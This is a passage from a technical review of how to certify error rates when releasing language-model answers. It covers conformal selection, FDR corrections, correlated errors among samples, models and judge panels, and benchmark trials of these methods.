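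$$\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}\cdot\frac{c_p}{c_g}}.$$

With $\rho$ = 0.5, a prompt would have to cost nine times as much as an answer to justify three answers per prompt.

A team that does want to release several answers per prompt has another option besides e-values. Benjamini and Yekutieli (2001), in *The control of the false discovery rate in multiple testing under dependency*, proved the result about positive dependence used earlier. They also gave a correction that works under any dependence, which is to run the Benjamini–Hochberg rule at the level

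$$\frac{\alpha}{1+\frac12+\frac13+\dots+\frac1m}.$$

The sum grows roughly like the logarithm of m. It is 3.6 for 20 answers, 7.5 for 1,000 and 9.8 for 10,000. Meeting a 10% target with 1,000 answers therefore requires running the rule at 1.3%.

The sum comes from the worst case. If a p-value lies between the thresholds for k − 1 and k releases, the rule can release that answer only with at least k − 1 others, so the answer contributes at most 1/k to the share of false releases. When the rule runs at level $\alpha$, each such interval has width $\alpha/m$. A wrong answer therefore contributes at most $\alpha/m$ times the sum in expectation, and m answers contribute at most $\alpha$ times the sum. For two answers the sum is 1.5, which limits the FDR to 15% at a 10% target. The earlier example had an FDR of 14.7%, so the correction cannot be much smaller without further assumptions.

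In the example with 20 new answers, the corrected thresholds are 0.0014k, so five p-values of 0.01 are too large for a release, even if they come from five different prompts. The subsampling e-values released all five answers in that case. The correction is simpler and treats all dependence as potentially harmful, whereas Lee and Ren's method accounts for which answers share a prompt.

### Why no guarantee holds for each prompt

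All these guarantees hold on average over prompts. A user with one hard question would prefer a guarantee for that question, such as "for every prompt, at most 10% of releases are wrong on average". On a prompt where every sample is wrong, any release is a false discovery, so the FDR is the probability that the system releases anything.

Suppose a system releases an answer to some new prompt 60% of the time. Now imagine a second world where all answers to this prompt are wrong but everything else, including their wording and scores, is the same. Because the variety of possible prompts is endless, this one almost certainly isn't in the calibration set, so the calibration data are the same in both worlds. The system therefore still releases an answer 60% of the time in the second world, but every release is an error. To keep the FDR at 10% in both worlds, it can release an answer at most 10%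 of the time, even if the answers are right. The same argument applies to every other prompt.

More samples do not solve this. A thousand identical answers may come from a sound method or from a mistake the model keeps repeating, and a guarantee without assumptions has to hold in both cases. The corresponding result for prediction intervals, mentioned earlier, applies when features vary continuously. Lee, Barber and Willett credit it to Vovk and others.

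Repeated graded answers make an intermediate guarantee possible. Lee, Barber and Willett construct prediction sets that limit the average *squared* error rate of individual prompts to $\alpha^2$. With $\alpha$ = 0.05, an ordinary guarantee would allow the method to fail every time on 5% of prompts, while the intermediate guarantee allows this on at most 0.25%. The intermediate guarantee requires samples that are independent given the prompt, and the sets can become much larger if the underlying model is poorly calibrated.

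A team can also certify error rates separately for a few kinds of prompt. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) groups questions by subject and level of difficulty. The method divides the failure probability among the groups and calculates a Clopper–Pearson limit for each. If a question's narrowest group has no certified threshold that releases an answer, the method tries a broader group. The leftover questions are harder than average, so the broader group's threshold must be calculated from such leftover questions.

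In Salem and colleagues' experiments, a single overall certificate exceeded its error limit in up to 47% of trials when the mix of questions changed. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the grouped method never exceeded the limit in 500 trials with either of the two more accurate models, but the share of questions it answered was 22 to 37 percentage points lower. On MMLU-Pro, a harder set, one of these models abstained on every question and the other exceeded the limit in some groups.

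The number of labels needed rises with the number of groups. For an error limit of 10% and a total failure probability of 5%, each of five groups needs at least 44 released calibration answers, all correct. With 100 groups, each needs at least 73, or 7,300 in total. Finer groups bring the guarantee closer to the individual prompt, but each group needs its own graded examples, which don't exist for a new research problem.

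## Measurements of how far samples and verifiers err together

The model of repeated sampling above assumes that answers are independent given the prompt. Fermi problems allow a direct test of this assumption because each error has a size and a direction. These problems ask for quantities that people can only estimate, such as how much coffee the visitors to a conference drink. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) collected 2.51 million answers to 529 such problems from 15 open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Each model answered each problem about 350 times, in teams of 2 to 30 whose members had no contact at first. An answer's error is its distance from the truth in orders of magnitude, so an estimate ten times too high has an error of 1.

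Write the error of answer $k$ to problem $j$ as

$$e_{jk}=b_j+u_{jk},$$

where $b_j$ is the model's mean error on the problem and $u_{jk}$ is what remains. Averaging N independent answers divides the variance of the second part by N and leaves the first part untouched.

The remainders of two teammates correlated at between −0.010 and +0.032, depending on the model, as independent sampling would produce. But differences in the bias $b_j$ between problems made up 90.6% of the variance of the errors in the median model. Averaging 30 answers therefore reduced the typical error by only 1.7% in the median model and by 5.4% at best. If the answers had also been unbiased on each problem, averaging would have reduced it by 74% to 79%.

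The independence holds only for a fixed prompt. Some models had received different prompt versions in different runs, and when Fortuna and Bertalanič ignored these differences, teammates' remainders correlated at up to 0.65.

Raising the sampling temperature from 0.4 to 1.0 more than quadrupled the spread of the answers but changed the error of a ten-member team by at most about 1%. After two rounds in which members read each other's answers and revised their own, their disagreement fell by 93% but the variance of $b_j$ was almost unchanged, so agreement reached this way is not evidence of accuracy.

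Different models also err on the same problems and in the same direction. The mean errors of two models correlated at 0.827 on average, but a few problems with extremely large or small answers inflate this figure. Robust measures give a correlation of 0.64 to 0.67. All the models guess too high for small quantities and too low for large ones, but the correlation is still 0.60 to 0.69 after removing this shared tendency. Mistakes in the answer key explain little of the correlation, since an audit flagged only 5.5% of the problems. The models were small and ran with extended reasoning switched off, so frontier models may share more or less of their error.

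*When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) measured this correlation for answers that are either right or wrong. It used logs of a small Llama model that had answered each of the 500 MATH-500 problems 256 times in each of five sessions. A problem's success rate hardly changed between sessions, and the correlation due to the session was about 0.0007. Across problems of different difficulty, two answers to the same problem correlated at 0.40. In logs from two larger Llama models, this correlation was 0.41 to 0.61, so the value of 0.5 in the earlier examples is realistic.

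On MATH-500, at least one of the 256 answers was right for 88% of problems, but the most common answer was right for only 45%. The second figure barely rose after 64 samples, because further samples only make it clearer which answer the model gives most often, even when that answer is wrong. The model was right more than half the time on only 20% of problems. On another 25%, the right answer won the vote without a majority because the wrong answers differed from each other.

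A verifier's errors can cluster by prompt too. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (Xin, 2026) studied rule-based checkers that graded eight answers to each of about 25,000 mathematics prompts. Errors on answers to the same prompt correlated at 0.53, so eight grades on one prompt give about as much information about a checker's error rate as 1.7 independent grades. The correlation was 0.69 for answers with square roots and near zero for answers with units written as text. A checker that misreads one form of answer may misjudge every sample in that form, but Xin did not separate this effect from prompt difficulty.

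### Different models, same mistakes

Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are right. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong. It covers 71 models from Helm, a Stanford leaderboard, and 349 from a Hugging Face leaderboard. Each Helm question has three wrong options, so random choices among them would agree 33% of the time, but the average pair agreed 60% of the time. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

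More accurate models had more similar errors. In a regression on the Helm data, two models of average accuracy from different companies gave the same wrong answer to 60% of the questions they both got wrong. Agreement was 2 percentage points higher if the models came from the same company, and 13.5 points higher if each was one standard deviation more accurate than average. On the Hugging Face data, the same difference in accuracy added 5 points, a shared company added 7 and a shared architecture added 8.

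This agreement does not prove that the models learned their mistakes from the same source. If one wrong option attracts 70% of the wrong answers and the other two attract 15% each, two unrelated models that are both wrong will choose the same option 53.5% of the time. Shared errors affect a vote in the same way whatever their cause. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. The majority of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, and the best single model on 90.5%.

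Newer models also fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 developers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Every model got the same 17 of 330 MATH-500 problems wrong (5.2%, 95% interval 3.0% to 8.1%). No method that picks one of the models' answers can be right on those problems. A statistical model fitted to the correlations between all pairs of models predicted that they would all be wrong on only 2.3% of problems.

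Pairwise correlations between models' errors don't determine how often all the models fail together. Suppose three models are each wrong half of the time, and the errors of every pair are uncorrelated. If the third model is wrong exactly when the first two are both wrong or both right, all three fail together 25% of the time. If it is wrong exactly when only one of the first two is wrong, all three never fail together.

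### What a panel of judges is worth

If models make the same mistakes, a panel of them provides less evidence than the same number of independent judges would. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave 1,000 pairs of sentences to nine judges from seven developers. The judges, which included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had to decide whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and a judge counted as wrong if its answer differed from their most common label.

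The errors of two judges correlated at $\bar\phi$ = 0.391 on average over the 36 pairs of judges. Dividing the number of judges, $k$, by the design effect gives the effective number of votes,

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}=\frac{9}{1+8\times0.391}=2.18.$$

With the same average correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1/0.391, or 2.6 votes.

The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of the items and the best single judge on 71.8%. Independent judges with the same kinds of error would have reached about 94% by majority vote. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors were independent.

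Ambiguity, at least as people experience it, explains little of the 0.391 average correlation between the judges' errors. When Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among items on which people disagreed to a similar degree, the average correlation fell to 0.06. On the 179 items where at least 80% of people chose the same label, the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456.

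In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) repeated the measurement with GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5, three Gemini models and five small open-weight models as judges. The judges had to pick the better response in each of 400 pairs from RewardBench, a test set for reward models.

| Panel | Judges | Average accuracy of a judge | Mean error correlation | Effective votes | Accuracy of the majority |
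|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small open-weight models | 5 | 66% | 0.20 | 2.77 | 70.5% |
| Gemini models | 3 | 87% | 0.42 | 1.64 | 88.2% |
| GPT, Claude and Grok | 3 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.41 | 93.3% |
| All six frontier models | 6 | 89% | 0.44 | 1.88 | 90.0% |
| All eleven models | 11 | 78% | 0.19 | 3.83 | 91.5% |

The most accurate panel has the fewest effective votes. This is possible because the effective number of votes describes how precisely a panel's average error rate is known, not how often its majority is right. Hossain and colleagues reversed the reference labels of selected pairs so that a group of judges with a shared bias would be wrong together. The effective number for a ten-judge panel rose from 3.4 to 6.0, even though its majority decisions became less reliable.

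Choosing judges from different developers is an uncertain way to reduce shared errors. In *SynthAVE* (2026), errors correlated at 0.53 within model families and 0.34 across them, and 21 judge configurations were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. In Kohli's panel, each of the three most strongly correlated pairs consisted of judges from different families.

Even a real drop in correlation may achieve little. If two judges accept wrong answers at rates $f_1$ and $f_2$, and these errors correlate at $\rho$, both accept a wrong answer at the rate

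$$f_1f_2+\rho\sqrt{f_1(1-f_1)\,f_2(1-f_2)}.$$

With both rates at 20%, lowering $\rho$ from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces joint acceptance from 9.8% to 8.2%. Lowering both rates to 15%, with $\rho$ still at 0.36, reduces it to 6.8%. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use this formula to explain their results for 15 open-weight models, whose verdicts they read from internal activations. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 but joint acceptance only from 9.8% to 8.9%. When they read the activations another way, joint acceptance was slightly higher across families than within them.

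### Using several verifiers in a certificate

The verifier described earlier accepts 90% of right candidates and 5% of wrong ones, so 85% of its acceptances are wrong when only 10 of 1,000 candidates are right. If the system also requires approval from a second verifier with the same error rates, and the two err independently, about 2 wrong candidates and 8 right ones remain, so 23% of those accepted are wrong. If their errors instead correlate at 0.56 among both right and wrong candidates, about 29 wrong ones and 9 right ones remain, so 77% are wrong, far more than the 23% obtained by multiplying the two verifiers' error rates.

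Conformal selection and threshold certificates don't multiply the verifiers' error rates, so they avoid the mistake of assuming that verifiers err independently. A team can combine the scores of all its verifiers by a fixed rule, treat the result as one verifier and calibrate it on graded answers. The guarantee then holds however the verifiers' errors depend on one another, but a panel whose verifiers make mostly the same errors releases fewer answers than its size might suggest.

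Whether a panel of verifiers improves on its best member depends on the task. Lee, Ma and colleagues (2026) found in *FUSE* that nine verifiers erred almost independently on problems proposed for the International Mathematical Olympiad. The answer with the highest average score was correct on 63.8% of the problems, compared with 59.7% for the best single verifier. On questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test at the limits of expert knowledge, averaging seven verifiers gave 51.4%, slightly below the 52.1% for an answer picked at random.

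The graded answers used to measure a verifier's false acceptance rate must come from the system's own generator. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models judged wrong answers to questions about medical images without knowing which model wrote them. They accepted their own wrong answers more readily than those of other models, even after the study adjusted for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were. A rate measured on another model's mistakes may therefore be too low.

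Unlabelled answers can reveal some shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues pair each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". If two judges both accept both claims, they must have accepted the same false one. The frequency of such cases is a lower bound on how often the judges err together. A high frequency is therefore grounds for rejecting a panel, but a low one doesn't show that the panel is reliable, because without labels, two judges that accept the false claim and reject the true one look the same as two judges that are right.

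All these measurements come from fixed sets of questions, mostly with separate model calls for each answer. Li and Hai (2026) show in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* that dependence measured this way can carry over to similar questions. Using 174,384 votes by 28 models, they estimated error correlations on half of the items and predicted how well committees would do on the other half. Their predictions explained 96.7% of the variation in committee losses, compared with 84.0% for predictions that assumed independence.

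Long agent runs can produce samples that branch from a common stretch of reasoning. *Realized versus Population Reliability* (2026) notes that such samples are not independent, and the same is true of the tree searches and shared memories described earlier. None of the studies above measures how strong this dependence is. Measuring it would take many graded runs of the same tasks, some started from scratch and some from a shared intermediate state. Without such data, a team cannot predict how much another hundred runs would add.

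## Benchmark trials with many graded answers

Most trials of conformal selection and threshold certificates use one answer per question, which avoids dependent samples. Researchers shuffle a benchmark of graded answers, calibrate the method on one part, and hide the grades of the rest. They apply the method to the answers with hidden grades, count the wrong answers it releases, and repeat with a new shuffle. Shuffling makes the calibration and test answers exchangeable, so a method with a valid proof should meet its target unless the code is faulty. The trials also measure the method's power, the share of right answers it releases, which the theorems don't determine.

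### Conformal selection

In 2024, Gui and colleagues tested conformal selection on 8,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA and 7,700 questions from CoQA, which asks about a passage the model can read. They used OPT-13B and LLaMA-2-13B-chat, which are weak models by current standards. Each run had 500 test questions and up to 2,000 graded answers, 30% for calibration and the rest for building the verifier. Over 500 runs, the FDR stayed at or below every target from 5% to 95%.

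Power depended heavily on the model. With a 5% target, the method released up to half of LLaMA-2's right answers on TriviaQA, where the model got about a quarter of the questions wrong. It released almost nothing from OPT-13B, which was wrong about half of the time.

Gui and colleagues also tried asking the model for the probability that its answer was true and releasing the answer if that probability was at least $1-\alpha$. The error rate under this rule exceeded the target, and the rule still released fewer right answers than conformal selection.

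Self-evaluation was a weak input for the verifier too. When Gui and colleagues trained verifiers on one input at a time, the best inputs measured how much the wording of 20 sampled answers overlapped. Part of this advantage could come from the grading rule, which also compares wording, but overlap was also the best input for chest X-ray reports, where the grades depend on medical findings.

Additional graded answers mainly made the results more stable. Power rose only slightly between 500 and 2,000 graded answers, and Gui and colleagues consider 500 enough for both tasks.

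Huang, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Model-agnostic Selective Labeling with Provable Statistical Guarantees*, ran a larger trial with newer models. They wanted a model to label part of a dataset and leave the rest to people. The benchmarks included MedMCQA (medical exam questions), MMLU (multiple-choice questions from many subjects) and Zebra-Logic (logic puzzles). The table gives averages over 1,000 runs.

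| Model and benchmark | Calibration answers | Base error | Target FDR | Realised FDR | Right answers released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, MMLU | 10% of the data | 18.2% | 10% | 10.0% | 88% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, MedMCQA | 10% of the data | 28.9% | 10% | 9.9% | 69% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MedMCQA | 10% of the data | 40.4% | 10% | 9.8% | 32% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, MATH-500 | 300 | 8.2% | 5% | 4.9% | 87% |
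| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, Zebra-Logic | 300 | 11.0% | 5% | 5.0% | 68% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B, Zebra-Logic | 300 | 31.4% | 5% | 4.8% | 0.01% |

Power usually falls as the base error rises, but the verifier matters just as much. With a 10% target, the DeepSeek model's power on Zebra-Logic was only 0.14%, although its base error was close to that of the larger Llama model on MedMCQA. The verifier was the model's average probability for the words it wrote, which did not separate DeepSeek's right solutions from its wrong ones. Using a model's stated confidence as the verifier is usually worse. In one comparison with a 7% target, power was above 50% with word probabilities and about 25% with stated confidence.

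The last row of the table also shows that an FDR of 5% doesn't guarantee that most released answers are right when a method releases almost nothing. The method released about 0.02% of 450 test answers per run, or roughly 90 answers over the 1,000 runs. An FDR of 4.8% means that at least 48 of them were wrong, so each had at best about an even chance of being right.

Apart from how it breaks ties, Huang and colleagues' method is equivalent to the one Gui and colleagues already used. Huang and colleagues present it as an improvement on conformal selection because it adjusts for the model's accuracy. They rank each new answer among only the $n_0$ wrong calibration answers, then run Benjamini–Hochberg at the higher level $\alpha(n+1)/(n_0+1)$. Multiplying their p-values and thresholds by $(n_0+1)/(n+1)$ gives those of Gui and colleagues.

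The comparison therefore measures the loss from leaving out the adjustment. For Qwen3-4B-Instruct on Zebra-Logic with a 10% target, the method released 73% of the right answers with the adjustment and 5% without it. Leaving it out in effect multiplies the target by the base error, which here lowers it to 10% of 20.9%, or about 2.1%. The realised FDR was 1.9%.

### Answers that arrive one at a time

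If answers arrive one by one and the team reruns conformal selection each time, an answer it has already released can stop qualifying. Suppose the target is 10% and the first answer has a p-value of 0.10, so the team releases it. If the second answer has a p-value of 0.20, the thresholds become 0.05 and 0.10, and neither answer qualifies, though someone may already have acted on the first.

*Online Conformal Selection with Accept-to-Reject Changes* (Liu, Xi and colleagues, 2025) prevents this by fixing each answer's share of the error budget in advance. The $t$-th answer gets a share $\gamma_t$, and the shares add up to at most 1. With $k$ releases, the $t$-th answer's threshold is $\alpha k\gamma_t$ instead of $\alpha k/m$. New arrivals can raise $k$ but never lower it, so the method may later release an answer it had passed over but never withdraws one.

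The method was tested on TriviaQA and CoQA with LLaMA-2-13B-chat, using 400 calibration answers and 200 test questions. Over 100 runs, the false discovery rate (FDR) on TriviaQA was at or below every target after 50, 100, 150 and 200 questions. In a trial on job applications with a 20% FDR target, power after 200 applications was about 80%, compared with about 10% for a Bonferroni correction that used the same shares.

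The shares limit how long the method remains useful. Liu and colleagues start the shares at 0.01 and multiply by 0.99 at each step, so the 200th answer gets about a seventh of the first answer's share and the 1,000th gets less than a twenty-thousandth. A slower decay keeps the method useful for longer but makes early answers harder to release.

### Threshold certificates

In *COIN*, Wang, Duan and colleagues tested thresholds certified with Clopper–Pearson limits on TriviaQA and on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice benchmark. They tested five language models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, set the failure probability to 5%, and calibrated on half of the data in each of 100 random splits. For Qwen2.5-14B and a target error rate of 15%, the average error among released answers was 14.2% on CommonsenseQA and 12.6% on TriviaQA. When they calibrated on only a tenth of the data, the averages fell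 to 13.1% and 10.2%. With fewer graded answers, the confidence limit includes a wider margin, which makes the certified threshold stricter. Conformal selection has no such margin, and having fewer graded answers mainly makes its results more variable.

Wang and colleagues report much higher power for their method than for conformal selection, for example 0.85 against 0.49 for the same model on CommonsenseQA with a 15% error target. But they count power as zero in every trial where the test error exceeds the target. A method that controls the *average* error can exceed its target in about half of the trials while working as intended. If that happened here, a score of 0.49 would correspond to a real power of about 0.98.

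The reported results show that the scoring rule rewards caution. On CommonsenseQA, a looser confidence limit based on Hoeffding's inequality scored higher than Clopper–Pearson (0.92 against 0.79 for one model). The Hoeffding limit is never below the Clopper–Pearson limit, so using it can't certify a more lenient threshold or release more right answers. Its higher score must come from fewer trials being set to zero.

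A certificate can be tested directly by counting how often the error exceeds the target. Lin and Dong (2026) did this in *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering*, using 1,000 calibration answers, a 15% error target and 100 splits. The table shows their results for LLaMA-3.1-8B on CoQA.

| How the threshold was chosen | Average error | Splits above the target | Right answers released |
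|---|---|---|---|
| Observed calibration error at most 15% | 16.6% | 67% | 68% |
| Clopper–Pearson limit at most 15% | 12.6% | 3% | 45% |
| Lin and Dong's rule | 14.5% | 14% | 53% |

The first two rows fit the theory. Protecting against thresholds that looked good only by luck means withholding about a third of the right answers that the system would otherwise release.

Lin and Dong's own rule is guaranteed only in the limit of large samples, and their results for it deserve little weight because they must come from a different version of the rule. As they define it, a threshold passes only if every stricter threshold also passes, including the one that releases a single calibration answer. With a 15% target, the single-answer threshold can never pass, so the rule would release nothing unless several answers tied for the highest score.

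Their MedMCQA figures also conflict, because releasing more answers from the same ranking cannot reduce the number of wrong ones. For LLaMA-3.1-8B, releasing the most confident 50% of answers supposedly gave 9.6 wrong answers per 100 questions, while their rule released 55% by the same ranking and gave 7.7.

### From a shuffled benchmark to real use

Repeating a trial 500 times tests a method on 500 divisions of the same questions, usually with the same model answers. It doesn't show how well the method would work on questions from elsewhere. This matters little for Huang and colleagues' purpose, because a team that labels a fixed dataset can calibrate on a random sample of it, as in the trial. A public question-answering service has no fixed dataset, since its users can ask about new subjects every day.

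In one test, Huang and colleagues made the two sources differ by calibrating an image classifier on ordinary photographs and applying it to artificially brightened ones. With a 10% target, the FDR was about 11.7% at all five levels of brightening, although the classifier's accuracy fell from 73% without brightening to 53% at the strongest level. The excess is small, but brightening photographs is also a milder change than moving from trivia to research questions.

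None of the language model trials above returned the winner of a best-of-N search. Gui and colleagues sampled 20 answers to each question but always graded the first one and used the whole set only to measure agreement. Wang and colleagues used the text that the model rated most likely. Calibrating on winners would keep the guarantees valid for best-of-N, but the power could be higher or lower than in these trials. A search finds right answers to more questions, but it also finds wrong answers with unusually high scores, which are the hardest for a threshold to exclude.

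### What counts as a right answer

The guarantees apply to correctness as defined by the researchers' chosen grading rule, and for free-text answers these rules are crude. Gui and colleagues accept an answer if its ROUGE-L score is at least 0.3. ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share, in the same order but not necessarily side by side. If the reference answer is "George Washington" and the model answers "George Bush", the two-word names share one word, so the wrong answer scores 0.5 and passes.

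Lin and Dong count the words in common and require a score of at least 0.5, which this answer also reaches. Wang and colleagues require a sentence similarity of 0.7. An error rate of 10% on CoQA or TriviaQA therefore means something different in each trial. Such mistakes are less likely with multiple-choice questions, where an answer either matches the key or doesn't.

If a grading rule sometimes fails right answers, as with the "Kit Kat Klub" answer mentioned earlier, but never passes wrong ones, the certificate remains valid for true correctness. Every wrong answer released is also graded as wrong, so the true error cannot exceed the certified error. However, such a rule reduces power. If it fails 5% of right answers at every score level, no threshold can bring the graded error below 5%.

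Lenient grading breaks the guarantee. Among released answers,

$$\text{true error}=\text{graded error}+\text{wrong answers passed}-\text{right answers failed},$$

with each term a share of the releases. If the graded error is 10%, the rule passes wrong answers that make up 8% of releases, and it fails right ones that make up 2%, the true error is 16%. More calibration data would not reveal the problem, because the same rule grades all of it.

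The chest X-ray trials rely on grades made by a model. CheXbert, the software that extracts the 14 findings, labels each one "positive", "negative", "uncertain" or "blank", and Gui and colleagues merge the last three. A report that calls pneumonia possible then counts the same as one that rules it out. Gui and colleagues acknowledge that CheXbert's scores can differ from human evaluation and suggest repeating the work with human grades.

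Bai and Jin replaced the pass mark of 12 matching findings with a weighted sum of missed and false findings. Each of their 100 runs used 100 reports for calibration and 200 for testing, and the average loss per released report stayed within its targets. The loss also stayed within its targets for predictions of how long patients would stay in intensive care, with 1,000 patients for calibration and 1,000 for testing. That loss was the squared error, which needs no grader because hospitals record the length of each stay. The X-ray loss is more detailed than a pass mark, but it still depends on CheXbert labeling both reports correctly.

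A team can combine many rough grades with a few careful ones. Suppose a threshold certificate limits the error rate under the rough grades to 10%. Experts then regrade 59 released answers drawn at random and find no wrong answer that the rough grading had passed. By the same calculation as for 59 right winners, the team can be 95% confident that such answers make up at most 5% of releases. The true error rate is therefore at most 15%, and the probability that this bound is false is at most 5% plus the certificate's own failure probability.

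The experts who grade the answers a second time should be people, because in the study by Rao and colleagues described earlier, two language models judged far fewer of the accepted answers wrong than human experts did. If either model were the second grader, many wrongly passed answers would go unnoticed and the 15% bound would not hold.

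## Benchmark trials with few graded answers

Benchmarks with answer keys supply hundreds or thousands of graded answers without manual grading. When an expert has to check each answer, a team may have only a few dozen. The theorems still hold, since none requires a minimum number of graded answers, but with so few the procedures often release no answers.

Balaji (2026), in *Certified by Abstention*, measured how often this happens. Seven open-weight models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters solved grade-school math problems from GSM8K, and each had between 67 and 158 graded problems for calibration. The grades came from an answer key, but a small team could grade that many by hand. Most of the comparisons involve three verifiers. One uses the probabilities of the words in the solution. Another decodes the model's intermediate activations into words and measures how these change from step to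 step. The third is a probe, a simple classifier that reads the activations directly. Balaji tested each of the 21 pairs of model and verifier on 1,000 random splits, with one solution per problem.

Balaji set targets relative to each model's base error, because a fixed target of 10% would mean little when one model is wrong 9% of the time and another 64%. The most informative target is 75% of the base error, which is 12% for a model that is wrong 16% of the time. Releasing every answer would miss that target, so the verifier has to help identify which answers to withhold.

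### The certification floor

Suppose a threshold releases $a$ calibration answers and all of them are right. If the true selective error were $\alpha$, this would happen with probability $(1-\alpha)^a$. A search over $G$ thresholds with a Bonferroni correction requires this probability to be at most $\delta/G$. Taking logarithms gives

$$a\ge\frac{\log(G/\delta)}{-\log(1-\alpha)}.$$

No threshold that releases fewer calibration answers can pass, however good the verifier is. With $\alpha=\delta=0.10$, this floor is 51 answers for 20 thresholds and 22 for one. Each wrong answer among those released raises it further:

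| Wrong answers among those released | Released answers needed, one threshold | Released answers needed, 20 thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22 | 51 |
| 1 | 38 | 72 |
| 2 | 52 | 90 |
| 3 | 65 | 106 |

If 5% of the released answers are wrong, which is half the permitted rate, a search over 20 thresholds needs about 195 released answers. None of the seven models had that many in its whole calibration set.

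The minimum number of error-free released answers rises roughly in inverse proportion to the target error rate. At a 5% target, a search over 20 thresholds needs 104 released answers without an error, but four of the seven models had fewer than 80 graded answers in total. Coverage at this target was about 0.1% at best. Qwen3-8B had 74 calibration problems, with about seven wrong answers among them. Even with the target set equal to its base error rate, the minimum was 58, so the verifier would have had to rank all seven wrong answers among the bottom 16.

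A sharper confidence bound would not help, because the binomial test behind the Clopper–Pearson limit is the most powerful test of these counts that does not use random numbers. Balaji tried two other bounds, and neither increased the number of answers released for any of the 21 pairs.

The next table shows the probe's results at 75% of the base error, with a failure probability of 10% and up to 20 thresholds. AUC is the probability that a verifier scores a randomly chosen right answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking.

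| Model | Calibration problems | Base error | AUC of the probe | Splits with a certificate | Average coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 158 | 64% | 0.81 | 38% | 6.3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 154 | 16% | 0.82 | 62% | 39.0% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 67 | 34% | 0.76 | 21% | 8.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 78 | 21% | 0.76 | 9% | 5.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 71 | 22% | 0.68 | 6% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 153 | 10% | 0.71 | 11% | 7.7% |
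| Qwen3-8B | 74 | 9% | 0.67 | 0.5% | 0.4% |

The procedure usually releases either nothing or a large share of the answers, so average coverage doesn't describe a typical run. The probe was also the best of the three verifiers. Over all 21 pairs, average coverage was 5%, and for 15 of them the procedure issued a certificate in at most 10% of splits.

Qwen3-4B and Qwen3.5-4B had almost the same number of graded problems, but the procedure certified Qwen3-4B far less often. Qwen3-4B's lower base error made its target stricter (about 8% instead of 12%), and its probe ranked answers less well. When the target equalled the base error, coverage across the seven models followed the verifier's AUC more closely than it followed the models' accuracy, but seven models are too few to confirm this pattern.

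### Many releases or none

Conformal selection has a floor of its own. If the p-value counts all $n$ graded answers in its denominator, as in the method of Gui and colleagues, it can never be smaller than $1/(n+1)$. Releasing $k$ of $m$ new answers under the Benjamini–Hochberg rule takes p-values of at most $\alpha k/m$, so any release must include at least

$$k\ge\frac{m}{\alpha(n+1)}$$

answers. If the p-value ranks a new answer among the $n_0$ wrong calibration answers only, $n_0$ replaces $n$ and the minimum rises.

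*Conformal Selection under Prevalence Shift* (Choi, 2026) gives an example with a batch of 2,000 candidates, a 10% target and 199 wrong calibration items. If candidates are ranked among these wrong items alone, the procedure must release at least 100 candidates or none. If the 199 come from 999 graded items, counting all 999 lowers the minimum to 20.

With the target equal to the base error, conformal selection released nothing in 74% of Balaji's splits on average. Balaji concludes that the requirement is perverse, because a more accurate model supplies fewer wrong answers to calibrate on. That is true only of the p-values Balaji used, which rank each new answer among wrong answers alone. For Qwen3-8B, they implied a minimum of 79 releases from a batch of 55, so a release was impossible. Counting all 74 graded answers would have lowered the minimum to about 8. The 74% figure is therefore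 weak evidence about the version that Gui and colleagues use.

Counting every label helps much less on hard problems, where nearly all graded answers are wrong and $n_0$ is close to $n$. Choi shows that when a batch contains fewer right answers than the minimum release, the error target limits how often the method can release anything. Suppose only 20 of the 2,000 candidates are right and any release must include at least 100. At least 80% of every release is then wrong, so to keep the false discovery rate at 10%, the method can release something in at most about 12% of cases, even with a perfect verifier. *Beyond Validity* (2026) derives a similar ceiling for anomaly detection. Even if every anomaly gets the smallest possible p-value, the share detected cannot on average exceed the probability that the procedure flags anything.

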